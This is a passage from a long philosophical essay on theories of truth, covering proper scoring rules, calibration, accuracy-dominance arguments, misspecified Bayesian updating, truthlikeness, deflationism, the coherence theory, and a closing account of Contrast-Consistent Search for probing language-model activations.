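Only the first term depends on x, and it is smallest when x = p. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but a penalty equal to the plain distance from the truth (1 − x if the proposition is true, x if it is false) is not. Under that rule, someone with a credence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting it honestly but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

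### Calibration

The same formula separates accuracy from calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days to which she gives 0.7, on 20 percent of the days to which she gives 0.2, and so on. Take all the days on which she reports x, and let f be the fraction of them on which it rained. Her average Brier penalty on those days is

(x − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term measures how badly calibrated she is. The second is large when she has put wet and dry days in the same group.

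Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Ann gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average penalty is 0.25. Bob says 0.9 on the wet days and 0.1 on the dry ones. He is less well calibrated than Ann, because it rains every time he says 0.9 and never when he says 0.1, but his average penalty is only 0.01. Ann's forecast is the same every day, so it wouldn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

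### Why credences should obey the laws of probability

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. The laws of probability require the two to add up to 1. An older argument for obeying these laws relies on bets. This person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument that doesn't involve money, using mathematics that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

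Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. Their Brier score, which measures inaccuracy, is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. The second pair is therefore more accurate whatever happens, and the person can work this out without knowing whether it will rain. Philosophers say that the second pair dominates the first.

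A diagram shows why this always happens. In a square, the horizontal axis is the credence in rain and the vertical axis is the credence in no rain. The ideal credences are the corner (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the Brier score is the squared distance to the correct corner. Credences that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between the two corners. If a point is off the line, a perpendicular from it meets the line at a point that is closer to both corners, by Pythagoras's theorem. For 0.6 and 0.6, that closer point is 0.5 and 0.5, and the squared length of the perpendicular, 0.02, is the difference between the two scores. If a point is already on the line, no other point is closer to both corners.

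The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general argument. One premise is that a continuous, strictly proper score measures how good credences are. The other is that it is irrational to hold credences that something else dominates, provided the alternative is not itself dominated. A theorem, which Predd and colleagues proved in a general form in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), supplies the rest. Credences that break the laws of probability are always dominated by some that obey them, and credences that obey them are never dominated. Probabilistic consistency therefore follows from the aim of matching the world. (Many writers call it "coherence", but it has nothing to do with the coherence theory of truth. Here the match with the world does all the work.)

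### How much depends on the score

The philosopher John Norton thinks the argument is circular. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, he replaces the square in Brier's formula with other powers. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the result fails even with a power of 2.01 or 1.99. Suppose, for example, that we use cubes and five horses are in a race. Whichever horse wins, consistent credences of 1/5 in each horse get a penalty of (4/5)³ + 4 × (1/5)³, or about 0.54, while credences of 1/3 in each get only about 0.44, although they add up to 5/3. With a power of 1, which is the plain distance, and two outcomes, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5.

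All these scores reward confidence in truths and penalise confidence in falsehoods, so the idea of accuracy alone doesn't single out Brier's. Joyce's original conditions did, but he later conceded that not all of them were well justified. He then defended proper scores by arguing that any consistent set of credences could be the uniquely right response to some evidence, for example when someone knows the chances. If a score isn't strictly proper, some people with the right credences would expect other credences to score at least as well, and could then abandon the right response for no reason.

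This seems a good reason to reject the cube, which would reward a person who knows that five horses have equal chances for overrating them all. But it doesn't entirely meet Norton's objection, because it protects only consistent credences. It also appeals to evidence, not just accuracy. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* that if accuracy is all that matters, strictly proper scores are not the only legitimate ones. The accuracy argument is best read as showing how accuracy and respect for known chances together lead to consistency.

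The credences that dominate an inconsistent set can also conflict with the evidence. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. All the consistent credences that dominate hers by the Brier score put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which contradicts what she knows. Lowering her credence in tails to 0.3 would make her credences consistent and fit the known chance. The new credences would not dominate her old ones, because they do worse if the coin lands tails, but their expected penalty by the known chance is lower, 0.42 against 0.51. Being dominated is a sign that something is wrong with her credences, but she needs her evidence to work out what to change.

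Another difficulty is that the replacements that improve on the same inconsistent credences can differ from one proper score to another, so she may have no alternative that is better by all of them. The argument also assumes that holding a credence doesn't affect its accuracy.

### When every hypothesis is false

Consistent credences can still be very far from the truth, even after a lot of evidence. Suppose a coin is fair, but an observer considers only two hypotheses, that its chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.7. She starts with equal credence in each and updates by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed result under each. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.4/0.7, a tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, and one of each multiplies them by 8/7. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are about 794 to 1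 in favour of 0.4. After another 50 of each, they are about 630,000 to 1, and she is almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.4 when it is actually 0.5.

The winner is the hypothesis with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are p and a hypothesis gives them probabilities q, this is

the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the outcomes.

It measures how much worse the logarithmic score is, on average, when someone uses the hypothesis instead of the true probabilities. For the fair coin, it is about 0.020 for the 0.4 hypothesis and 0.087 for the 0.7 one.

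Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), in which credence concentrates near the available hypotheses with the least divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) use examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* to show that this requires some conditions. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that more data generally doesn't cure the problem. One common remedy is to give each observation less weight. At half weight, the odds after the first hundred tosses would be about 28 to 1 instead of 794 to 1. The observer would grow confident more slowly, but she would still end up believing in 0.4.

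Her forecasts also get worse. At the start, her equal credences in the two hypotheses gave heads a probability of 0.55. By the end she gives it about 0.4, which is twice as far from the correct value. Her initial uncertainty happened to make the errors of the two hypotheses partly cancel, and updating removed that effect. An agent that is small compared with its world will almost inevitably lack the true hypothesis.

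Which hypothesis is closest also depends on the score. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, and the only hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.25. The Brier score favours 0.01, which is numerically nearer to 0.1. The logarithmic score favours 0.25, because it penalizes 0.01 heavily each time the coin lands heads. Bayes's rule uses the logarithmic score implicitly, and Jewson describes methods that replace it with other scores and so settle on other hypotheses. All these scores measure closeness by how well a hypothesis predicts the data someone is collecting, and even Ptolemy's theory does fairly well by that standard.

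### Closeness to the truth

Karl Popper wanted to define how close a theory's content is to the truth. He thought scientific theories were probably all false, but that later ones could still be nearer the truth. The solar system has eight planets, so someone who says nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who says nine billion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without losing any truths.

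In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. If someone adds the truth that the Earth has one moon to the false theory that there are nine planets, the new theory also implies a new falsehood, that there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon. Removing errors doesn't help either. A theory that says there are nine planets and Mars has no moons implies that either there aren't nine planets or Mars has no moons. That is true, because there aren't nine planets, but the theory no longer implies it if someone drops the claim about Mars.

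Tichý suggested counting mistakes about basic features instead. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Miller replied that the count depends on the language. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. The true weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan.

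| Theory | Mistakes | The same theory in Miller's terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Logic alone doesn't make "minnesotan" more artificial than "rainy". We define "minnesotan" using "hot" and "rainy", but a speaker of Miller's language could define "rainy" as "hot exactly when minnesotan". This is Newman's problem again, and one reply is Lewis's, that some properties are more natural than others. Tichý replied that the two languages don't express the same propositions, since different possibilities count as neighbours in each. That avoids a contradiction, but it leaves speakers of the two languages with no common measure of progress. Truth doesn't have this problem, since a true theory stays true when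 translated into Miller's terms.

Credences raise the same question. The Brier score penalizes certainty that there are nine planets as much as certainty that there are nine billion. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that scores of this kind can't measure closeness to the truth. One of his examples is the flag of Suriname, which has one star. Someone who is certain that it has two seems closer to the truth than someone who divides her credence equally between two and three. But the Brier penalty for their credences in "one", "two" and "three" is 2 for the first person and 1.5 for the second.

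Joyce answers this sort of objection by saying that a nearly correct belief usually supports other beliefs that are true. Kepler was wrong that the Earth's orbit is an exact ellipse, but his belief led to more truths than Copernicus's belief in circles. Oddie replies that this advantage disappears once every possible answer counts. Others think a proper score can reflect closeness to the truth after all, among them Miriam Schoenfield in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2019), Jeffrey Dunn in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, and most recently Mărginean in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (2026).

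Dunn proposes giving some propositions more weight than others. In the flag example, scoring only "at most one star" and "at most two stars" is enough. Certainty in two stars then has an inaccuracy score of 1, while the divided credence has a score of 1.25, which is the order Oddie wanted. The method works here because everyone agrees that two lies between one and three. For theories of the weather or the solar system, someone first has to decide which errors are small.

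## Deflationism

Deflationists reject most theories' assumption that all truths have something in common, such as a match with the world, that philosophers can discover. They think a complete account of truth needs only the instances of the T-schema, one for each claim, such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares two truths. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of its political history, and the Earth goes round the Sun because of the physics of the solar system. These claims don't seem to be true for any common reason, whereas any two mammals are mammals because of their shared ancestry. A correspondence theorist will say that both claims match the facts, but deflationists can take that as an elaborate way of saying that both are true.

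### Ramsey, Quine and Horwich

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1927 that someone who says it is true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered. Philosophers call this the redundancy theory. Ramsey saw that a remark such as "he is always right" is harder to analyze, because it doesn't specify the man's claims. His solution amounts to "for all p, if he asserts that p, then p". But English has no ordinary pronoun that can replace the last p, so we add "is true" to turn "if he asserts it, then it" into a sentence.

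In 1970, the American logician W. V. O. Quine gave a similar account of the word "true". Quotation marks turn "snow is white" into the name of a sentence. Adding "is true" cancels them, so that the speaker is talking about snow again. Quine therefore called the word a device of disquotation. Talking about sentences is useful when there are too many to list. For example, "if time flies, then time flies" is one of an unlimited number of logical truths with the same form, and we can assert them all at once by saying that every sentence of that form is true.

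The word "true" works the same way outside logic. Suppose a juror believes that everything a witness said is true, although she has forgotten half of it. Her belief amounts to an endless list of claims such as "if the witness said the car was red, it was red" and "if the witness said it was raining, it was raining." When she reads in the transcript that the witness said the car was red, she can infer that it was red. Horwich (1998) holds in *Truth* that the word exists only to let us express such generalizations.

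Horwich calls his version minimalism. He drops Ramsey's claim that "it is true that snow is white" and "snow is white" have the same meaning, since the juror's inference requires only that each follow from the other. He also applies "true" to propositions, where Quine applied it to sentences. The sentence "snow is white" could have meant that grass is green, and then white snow would not have made it true, but the proposition that snow is white would still have been true.

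The minimal theory consists of all claims of the form "the proposition that p is true if and only if p". Nobody can write it out, because there are infinitely many of these claims and some concern propositions that no existing language can express. Horwich leaves out the instances that lead to the liar paradox. He also accepts one addition from the philosopher Anil Gupta, that only propositions are true, because the list alone doesn't imply that Julius Caesar isn't true.

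Tarski was not a deflationist. He used his schema as a test that any definition of truth must pass, and correspondence theorists say their definitions pass it too. Yudkowsky's appeal to Tarski is therefore compatible with both deflationism and the correspondence theory.

### How it differs from correspondence

Pollock (2012), in *The p, the whole p, and nothing but the p*, defends minimalism to general readers. When a reader asked how it differs from correspondence, Pollock answered that a correspondence theory assumes more than the word "true" needs. Idealists, for example, believe there is no world outside the mind. If truth is a match with the external world, then "idealism is true" means that the absence of an external world matches the external world. Pollock thinks idealists are wrong, but not because they misunderstand English.

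A correspondence theorist can avoid this by allowing a match with any kind of reality, mental or physical. But the less the theory requires of the match, the harder the theory is to distinguish from the T-schema. Mathematics is a better example for Pollock's side. "Seventeen is prime" is true if and only if seventeen is prime, and the schema doesn't require the belief to map any part of the world. How anyone knows that seventeen is prime remains a puzzle, but deflationists can treat it as a puzzle about numbers.

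Deflationists must explain why truth depends on the world. It seems right that "snow is white" is true because snow is white. But if the two sides of that "because" mean the same thing, the claim becomes "snow is white because snow is white", which explains nothing. Horwich replies that physics explains why snow is white, and the T-schema then explains why the proposition is true. This gives the right order of explanation, but the order comes from physics, since the schema works equally well in both directions.

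### The isolated AI

Yudkowsky comes close to deflationism in *The Useful Idea of Truth* before turning away from it. He considers replacing "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" with a statement of what Jane believes followed by "also, the sky is blue". Both versions give a listener the same information. His isolated AI always talks the second way, and it knows that rewriting its memory won't change what its sensors detect. On his account, it lacks a general concept of truth for stating rules such as the one about accurate maps and the airport. He says cats can sit on chairs without any general idea of sitting, but people need the idea to design a better chair.

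Deflationists can agree with nearly all of this. Without the word "accurate", the airport rule becomes an endless list. If the map shows a bridge at Mill Street and there is one, a driver who plans to cross the river there will get across. If the map shows a tunnel under the hill and there is one, a driver who heads for it will get through. "Accurate" sums up this list, just as "true" sums up the juror's belief about the witness.

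The AI might not even need the word "true". Horwich points out that a language with variables for whole sentences, like Ramsey's p, could express the same generalisations. If the AI's designers gave it such a language, it could record that travellers do better with a map that shows that p only if p, whatever p may be.

The AI in the thought experiment lacks only a way to generalise, so the experiment supports the deflationist account of why people have the word "true". Yudkowsky calls truth a "map-territory correspondence", but to defend that view he would also have to show that accurate maps share a property that explains why they work.

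His other rule, that nobody draws an accurate map with closed eyes, seems more informative about the match. A person's beliefs about a bridge depend on the bridge only because light or something else connects the two. But Horwich accepts such explanations too. People learn to say "that's red" in good light when something red is in front of them, and "that's green" when something green is. Together, these explanations show why observation reports tend to be true, and none of them requires a theory of truth.

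One LessWrong reader compared the essay to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it. Another remarked that minimalists treat "true" as a linguistic convenience, whereas Yudkowsky wants to say how people get accurate beliefs in general. On this reading, the essays explain how beliefs come to match the world but offer no theory of truth. Pollock similarly accepts something like correspondence in his account of how people find things out, but not in his account of what "true" means. The reading fits Yudkowsky's arguments better than it fits his intentions. It even fits his example of a photon that nobody can observe, since a deflationist can say that "the photon still exists" is true if and only if the photon still exists, whether or not anyone can check.

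### The success argument

The airport rule is also the start of a well-known objection to deflationism, which Putnam and the American philosopher Hartry Field developed in the 1970s and 1980s. People with true beliefs tend to get what they want. If truth explains their success, it looks like a real property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Mary, who wants to get to a party. The argument goes as follows:

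1. Mary believes that the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, so she goes there.
2. Her belief is true, and she gets to the party. If the party had been at 1001 Southside Avenue, her belief would have been false and she would probably have missed it.
3. In general, people tend to reach their goals if their beliefs about how to reach them are true.
4. A property that appears in a causal generalisation like this one is a real property with a nature of its own. Being metal, for example, explains why some objects conduct electricity.
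5. Truth is therefore a real property with a nature of its own, and deflationism is false.

Horwich answers with a derivation about a man called Bill, who wants a beer and thinks he can get one by nodding. The same reasoning applies to Mary, who wants to be at the party and believes that if she goes to 1001 Northside Avenue, she will be at the party. People who want something and believe that an action will bring it about normally take that action, so she goes. Suppose her belief is true. By the T-schema, if she goes to 1001 Northside Avenue, she will be at the party. She does go, so she is at the party.

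Truth enters the explanation when we suppose that Mary's belief is true, and the next step removes it. We could have left it out by supposing directly that going to that address would get her to the party. Beyond that, the explanation needs only her psychology and the party's location. Since the same steps work for other beliefs of this kind, deflationists read premise 3 as a summary of endlessly many such explanations. They usually reject premise 4, because "true" can appear in a causal generalisation just to sum up a list.

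This account of Mary's success is convincing but incomplete. The derivation yields each instance of premise 3, but nobody can go through them all to reach the general claim. Horwich gets from instances to general claims about propositions by relying on a principle that such a claim holds because all its instances do. This principle is plausible, but it goes beyond the T-schema. The isolated AI would need a similar principle, since the rules it lacks are general.

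Field, who later became a deflationist, objected in 1972 that a list is no substitute for a theory. Chemists could once have listed the valence of every element, the number that governs how it combines with others, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. But they rightly wanted to know what valence was. Horwich replies that the laws of valence are discoveries, and would look like a huge coincidence if nothing deeper explained them, whereas nobody needs an experiment to learn that "snow is white" is true if snow is white. This is a good defence of the schema, but it doesn't cover premise 3, which describes a regularity in human behaviour that does need an explanation.

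Horwich extends his answer to credences. He argues that if someone's credences move closer to the truth, the expected value of each action moves closer to its actual value. This is correct for an action with two possible outcomes, but it can fail with three. Suppose a bet could leave a woman £10 richer, £10 poorer or no better off, and would in fact leave her no better off. If her credences in the three outcomes are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, her expected gain is zero, which matches the actual result. If they are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.6, each is closer to the truth, but her expected gain is 80p. More accurate credences still usually help people choose well.

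### What would decide between them

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, objects that Horwich misses the pattern when many successes come from one source. Suppose a woman crosses a city by a hundred different routes, all planned with the same map, and always arrives. Horwich can explain each arrival, but his explanations leave out the common factor, which is that the map's layout matches the city's. This match also gives her a reason to expect the next route to work.

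Will Gamester raises a similar problem about coincidence. If ten guests all have the right address, it is no coincidence that they all reach the party. It would be a coincidence if they all had wrong addresses and ten unrelated accidents brought them to the right door. Explaining each arrival separately doesn't seem to capture this difference. But a deflationist can describe what the guests with the right address have in common without using the word "true", by saying that each guest believed the party was at a particular address and the party was at that address.

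Wrenn (2011), in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, agrees with Kitcher that deflationists need to explain systematic success, but argues that causal correspondence theories explain it no better. He says the causal connections that fix what a word refers to don't explain why actions succeed. That seems right about Mary, who reaches the party because of where it is and where she goes, whatever the history of the name "Northside Avenue". The argument is less persuasive about the map, because the map's layout does help explain the hundred arrivals.

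A deflationist can also describe the layout without the word "true", by saying that one place is to the left of another on the map exactly when it is to the west in the city. This is still a match between map and territory. Horwich accepts such matches but treats them as part of how the map is interpreted. Suppose the right interpretation of a map is that Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw. Then the map is true if and only if Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw. The map's structure helps settle its interpretation, and the T-schema is then enough to state when the map is true.

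Much of the dispute therefore depends on what makes one thing represent another. The T-schema helps only with claims that someone can already interpret, so it can't be used to work out what a beaver's tail slap means or what a pattern in the isolated AI's memory is about. Suppose a single relation, such as the biological function Millikan appeals to, determined what all these things represent and also explained why acting on them works. Truth would then have a nature, because a state would be true when the truth condition fixed by that relation holds. Field hoped for a causal theory of this sort in 1972.

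Horwich thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if one relation did all this, and points out that nobody has made a causal theory of reference work. He explains the meaning of words by how people use them, without appealing to truth conditions. If a theory like that succeeds, or if maps, tail slaps and arithmetic represent things in unrelated ways, little case remains for a deeper theory of truth. The usual theories of meaning still rely on truth conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that their rivals need a lot more work. Some deflationists reply that "true" is only a device for generalising in those theories too. Maps favour Field's old hope, but arithmetic favours Horwich, since nobody is causally connected to the number seventeen.

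## The coherence theory

Coherence theorists agree with correspondence theorists, and against deflationists, that truth has a nature for philosophers to discover. But they think this nature lies in how beliefs relate to one another, so a map is true because it fits with other maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes the theory as holding that a proposition is true if and only if it "coheres with some specified set of propositions". A coherence theorist must then explain what coherence is and which set a proposition has to cohere with.

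Consistency with a set of propositions is too weak a requirement for truth. Everything people believe is consistent with Napoleon's having had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and also with his having had an odd number, but both can't be true. Stronger versions of the coherence theory require the set to entail the proposition, or require the propositions to explain one another, as the English philosopher F. H. Bradley held. The set might be the largest consistent set of propositions that people now believe, what people would believe at the end of inquiry (Putnam's view for a time), or the beliefs of an omniscient being.

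Bradley and other British idealists came to the theory through metaphysics. They thought reality is something like a collection of beliefs, which leaves nothing else for a belief to match. (Some scholars think Bradley actually identified a true judgment with reality.) In 1939 the American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that people test a belief by seeing whether it coheres with others. If truth were a match with the world, this test could fail, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match anything. Blanshard concluded that truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that the argument works only if coherence is an infallible test, and there is little reason to think it is.

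Otto Neurath was a logical positivist, not an idealist. The logical positivists wanted philosophy to follow science. He compared people to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea without ever putting into dry dock. People can replace any belief, but they have to rely on other beliefs while they do it.

Two other ideas share the name. One is probabilistic consistency, which someone can have while being certain that the Moon is made of cheese. The other is coherentism about justification, which holds that people are entitled to a belief when it fits with their other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern defenders of this view usually accept a correspondence theory of truth or take truth for granted.

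### Comparing maps with maps

Neurath and his fellow positivist Carl Hempel argued that nobody can get outside their beliefs to compare them with the facts. *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives a modern version in terms of models. With the missing steps filled in, it goes as follows:

1. To find out whether a belief corresponds to the world, someone would have to compare it with the world.
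2. People have access to the world only through models, such as the scene their visual system constructs or the theory they use to read an instrument.
3. So when people think they are comparing a belief with the world, they are comparing it with another model, which they happen to trust.
4. The most they can establish in this way is that the belief coheres with their other models.
5. A belief's truth consists in something that people can establish.
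6. So truth consists in coherence.

Suppose a visitor says that a portrait shows a scar on the left cheek but that in reality the scar is on the right. "Reality" here is what the visitor sees when looking at the person's face. A psychologist may say that two patches of colour look the same to her subjects but differ in reality. In her case, what people see is the model being tested, and "reality" is the reading of an instrument, which she trusts because of a theory of optics.

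The post accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the conclusion, because it would mean that someone floating in a void and hallucinating a perfectly coherent set of models had reached the truth, even though "the world has just disappeared" from the account. The post therefore turns to pragmatism.

Most correspondence theorists reject step 5. The first four steps may limit how people check beliefs without changing what makes those beliefs true. Similarly, doctors can measure a patient's temperature only with thermometers, and can check a thermometer only against other thermometers, but a fever isn't an agreement among thermometers. Several readers of the post made this objection. One also questioned step 2, noting that a camera pointed at a tree records information about it, and that looking at a tree seems to be access to it in the same sense. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher,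 was more hopeful and held that coherence is good evidence that beliefs match the facts.

Coherence theorists need a reason to think that correspondence is impossible, and James Young offers one based on meaning. He argues that a sentence gets its truth condition from the circumstances in which speakers make a practice of asserting it, and that these must be circumstances they can recognise as justifying the sentence. If speakers can recognise only that the sentence coheres with their beliefs, then coherence with those beliefs is its truth condition.

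This argument supports step 5, but it relies on a confusion between what people recognise and how they recognise it. A child learns to say "it's raining" when it rains. She relies on her eyes and many other beliefs, but what she learns to recognise is rain. People also understand sentences whose truth they could never recognise, because they know the words from other sentences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the claim that Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807. No evidence survives, so neither this claim nor any rival claim about the number coheres with anyone's beliefs. Coherence theorists say it begs the question to assume that one of these claims is true anyway. But the T-schema makes the problem harder to dismiss. If "Austen wrote exactly ten sentences that day" isn't true, then she didn't write exactly ten. The same reasoning applies to every other number, including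 zero, so there is no number of sentences that she wrote that day, which contradicts something everyone believes.

A coherence theorist could restrict the T-schema, though this has considerable drawbacks, or appeal to an omniscient being, whose beliefs would include the right number. But an omniscient being is one that knows every truth, so this second explanation of truth seems circular.

### Fairy tales and post-utopians

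Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that a false proposition can cohere with a set of propositions as well as a true one can. A fictional story may even be more coherent than most people's opinions. The usual example is the proposition that Jane Austen was hanged for murder, which would cohere with a long and consistent invented history of her trial. The coherence theory seems to have no grounds for preferring the proposition that she died in her bed.

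Coherence theorists can't answer that the second story agrees with the facts, because that would appeal to correspondence. Choosing the largest or simplest system doesn't settle the matter either, since two systems could be equally large and simple. Their better answer is that a set of propositions counts only if people believe it, and nobody believes the story of the trial.

Ralph Walker replied that the theory then relies on the fact that people believe one set and not the other. If the coherence theorist says that "people believe this set" is true because people believe that too, the same question arises again. The fairy tale can also include the claim that everyone believes it. Young answers that a coherence theorist may accept that people have beliefs, as long as propositions about those beliefs are still true only by coherence. This makes the theory consistent, but a form of Russell's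 objection remains. Suppose a forger in the twenty-first century persuades everyone that Austen was hanged. On the version that counts current beliefs, the forgery makes it true that she was hanged in the nineteenth century. A version that counts only the beliefs people would hold at the end of inquiry avoids this if someone would eventually expose the forgery, but not if the forger has burned all the evidence.

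*The Useful Idea of Truth* gives a smaller-scale example of a similar problem. Yudkowsky calls a literature professor's beliefs about "post-utopian" Elaine and her "colonial alienation" floating, because they support each other but connect to nothing else.

A coherence theorist can fairly reply that a system is less coherent if it breaks up into parts with few connections between them, as the American philosopher Laurence BonJour proposed when writing about justification. Two labels that support only each other are a clear case. But the professor could easily add connections by claiming that post-utopians reject the pastoral novel, that they influenced the neo-ironists, and that Elaine moved away from the movement in her later books. The labels would then have plenty of connections, but they still might not constrain what Elaine's novels are like.

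Yudkowsky suggests a better test, which is to show new books by unknown writers to several professors separately and see whether they agree on which are post-utopian. If they do, they are detecting something in the writing, even if they can't say what. This test also looks for agreement, but between people who have each read the books and haven't conferred. Most coherence theorists about justification make a similar concession and give a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour, for example, relied on beliefs that come to people spontaneously, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that it is raining.

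For some subjects, this kind of outside check may not exist. Quine thought that scientists can test their claims against nature, while people can judge a moral claim only by their own moral standards, and he concluded that ethics has to settle for a coherence theory. Moral truths would then not need a territory. However, if people widely held a consistent moral code that permitted slavery, it would be true among those who held it that slavery was permissible.

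### When agreement is evidence

Even if truth isn't coherence, coherent beliefs might be more likely to be true. Suppose three witnesses give separate reports: one says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he owns the type of gun the robber used, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. Even if none of the witnesses is very trustworthy, their reports together make a strong case. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis called such a set of claims "congruent", meaning that each is more probable if the others are true.

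It is natural to conclude that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no measure of coherence makes this hold in general. They considered witnesses who are equally reliable and who don't influence one another. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability that the witness makes it if it is true. A perfect witness has an x of 0 and a useless one has an x of 1. Before anyone speaks, let a₀ be the probability that all three claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Once all three witnesses have reported, the probability that everything they said is true is

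a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Bovens and Hartmann compared two sets of claims that start out equally probable as a whole:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, after reports with x = 0.1 | All true, after reports with x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

If the witnesses are reliable, the main risk is that one of them is wrong. This is more likely in set A, so set B is more probable. If they are unreliable, there is also a serious risk of two errors, which is far more likely in set B, so set A is more probable. But a set's coherence depends on how its claims are related, not on who reports them. So whichever set is more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of witness reliability.

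Erik Olsson proved a separate result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. In one example, each witness either knows who the robber is or picks a suspect at random, and both name the same man. If each had a 0.5 chance of knowing, the probability that he is guilty is 0.93 with ten suspects and 0.90 with two, because two random picks are less likely to agree when there are ten suspects. If each had only a 0.1 chance of knowing, the probability is 0.33 with ten suspects and 0.60 with two, because any one of ten suspects was less likely to be guilty in the first place. No ranking of the two cases by coherence alone can therefore match the probability of guilt for both kinds of witness.

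These results still leave coherence some value as evidence. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is assuming any two sets can be ranked, so A and B may not be comparable. In *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, Meijs and Douven describe several other ways for coherentists to escape both results. But everyone in this debate accepts that the value of agreement depends on the witnesses. If one witness copied the others, or if none of them knew anything, their agreement would be worth very little.

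### A consistency test for language models

Researchers have tried using consistency to find out what a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, has learned about the world. People often can't supply the right answers, and the text a model produces may repeat common mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching inside the network for something that is logically consistent in the way truth should be. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the simplest version of the idea.

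CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and turns each into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". The network processes both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers that its units produce. They subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the words "yes" and "no" don't give the answer away. They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Its training only minimises this loss, averaged over the questions:

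[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term penalises inconsistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by penalising the smaller of the two probabilities, so that the probe has to favour one answer. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

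Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7 percent of the time. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by first showing them a series of questions with wrong answers. In one model, this reduced the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But a series of correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

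As Burns and colleagues acknowledged, the loss cannot distinguish a probe that gets everything right from one that confidently calls every truth false and every falsehood true, because both are equally consistent. For their tests, they scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, then kept the better result. They also found that a standard method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most scored 70.1 percent, so consistency seems to have added about one percentage point.

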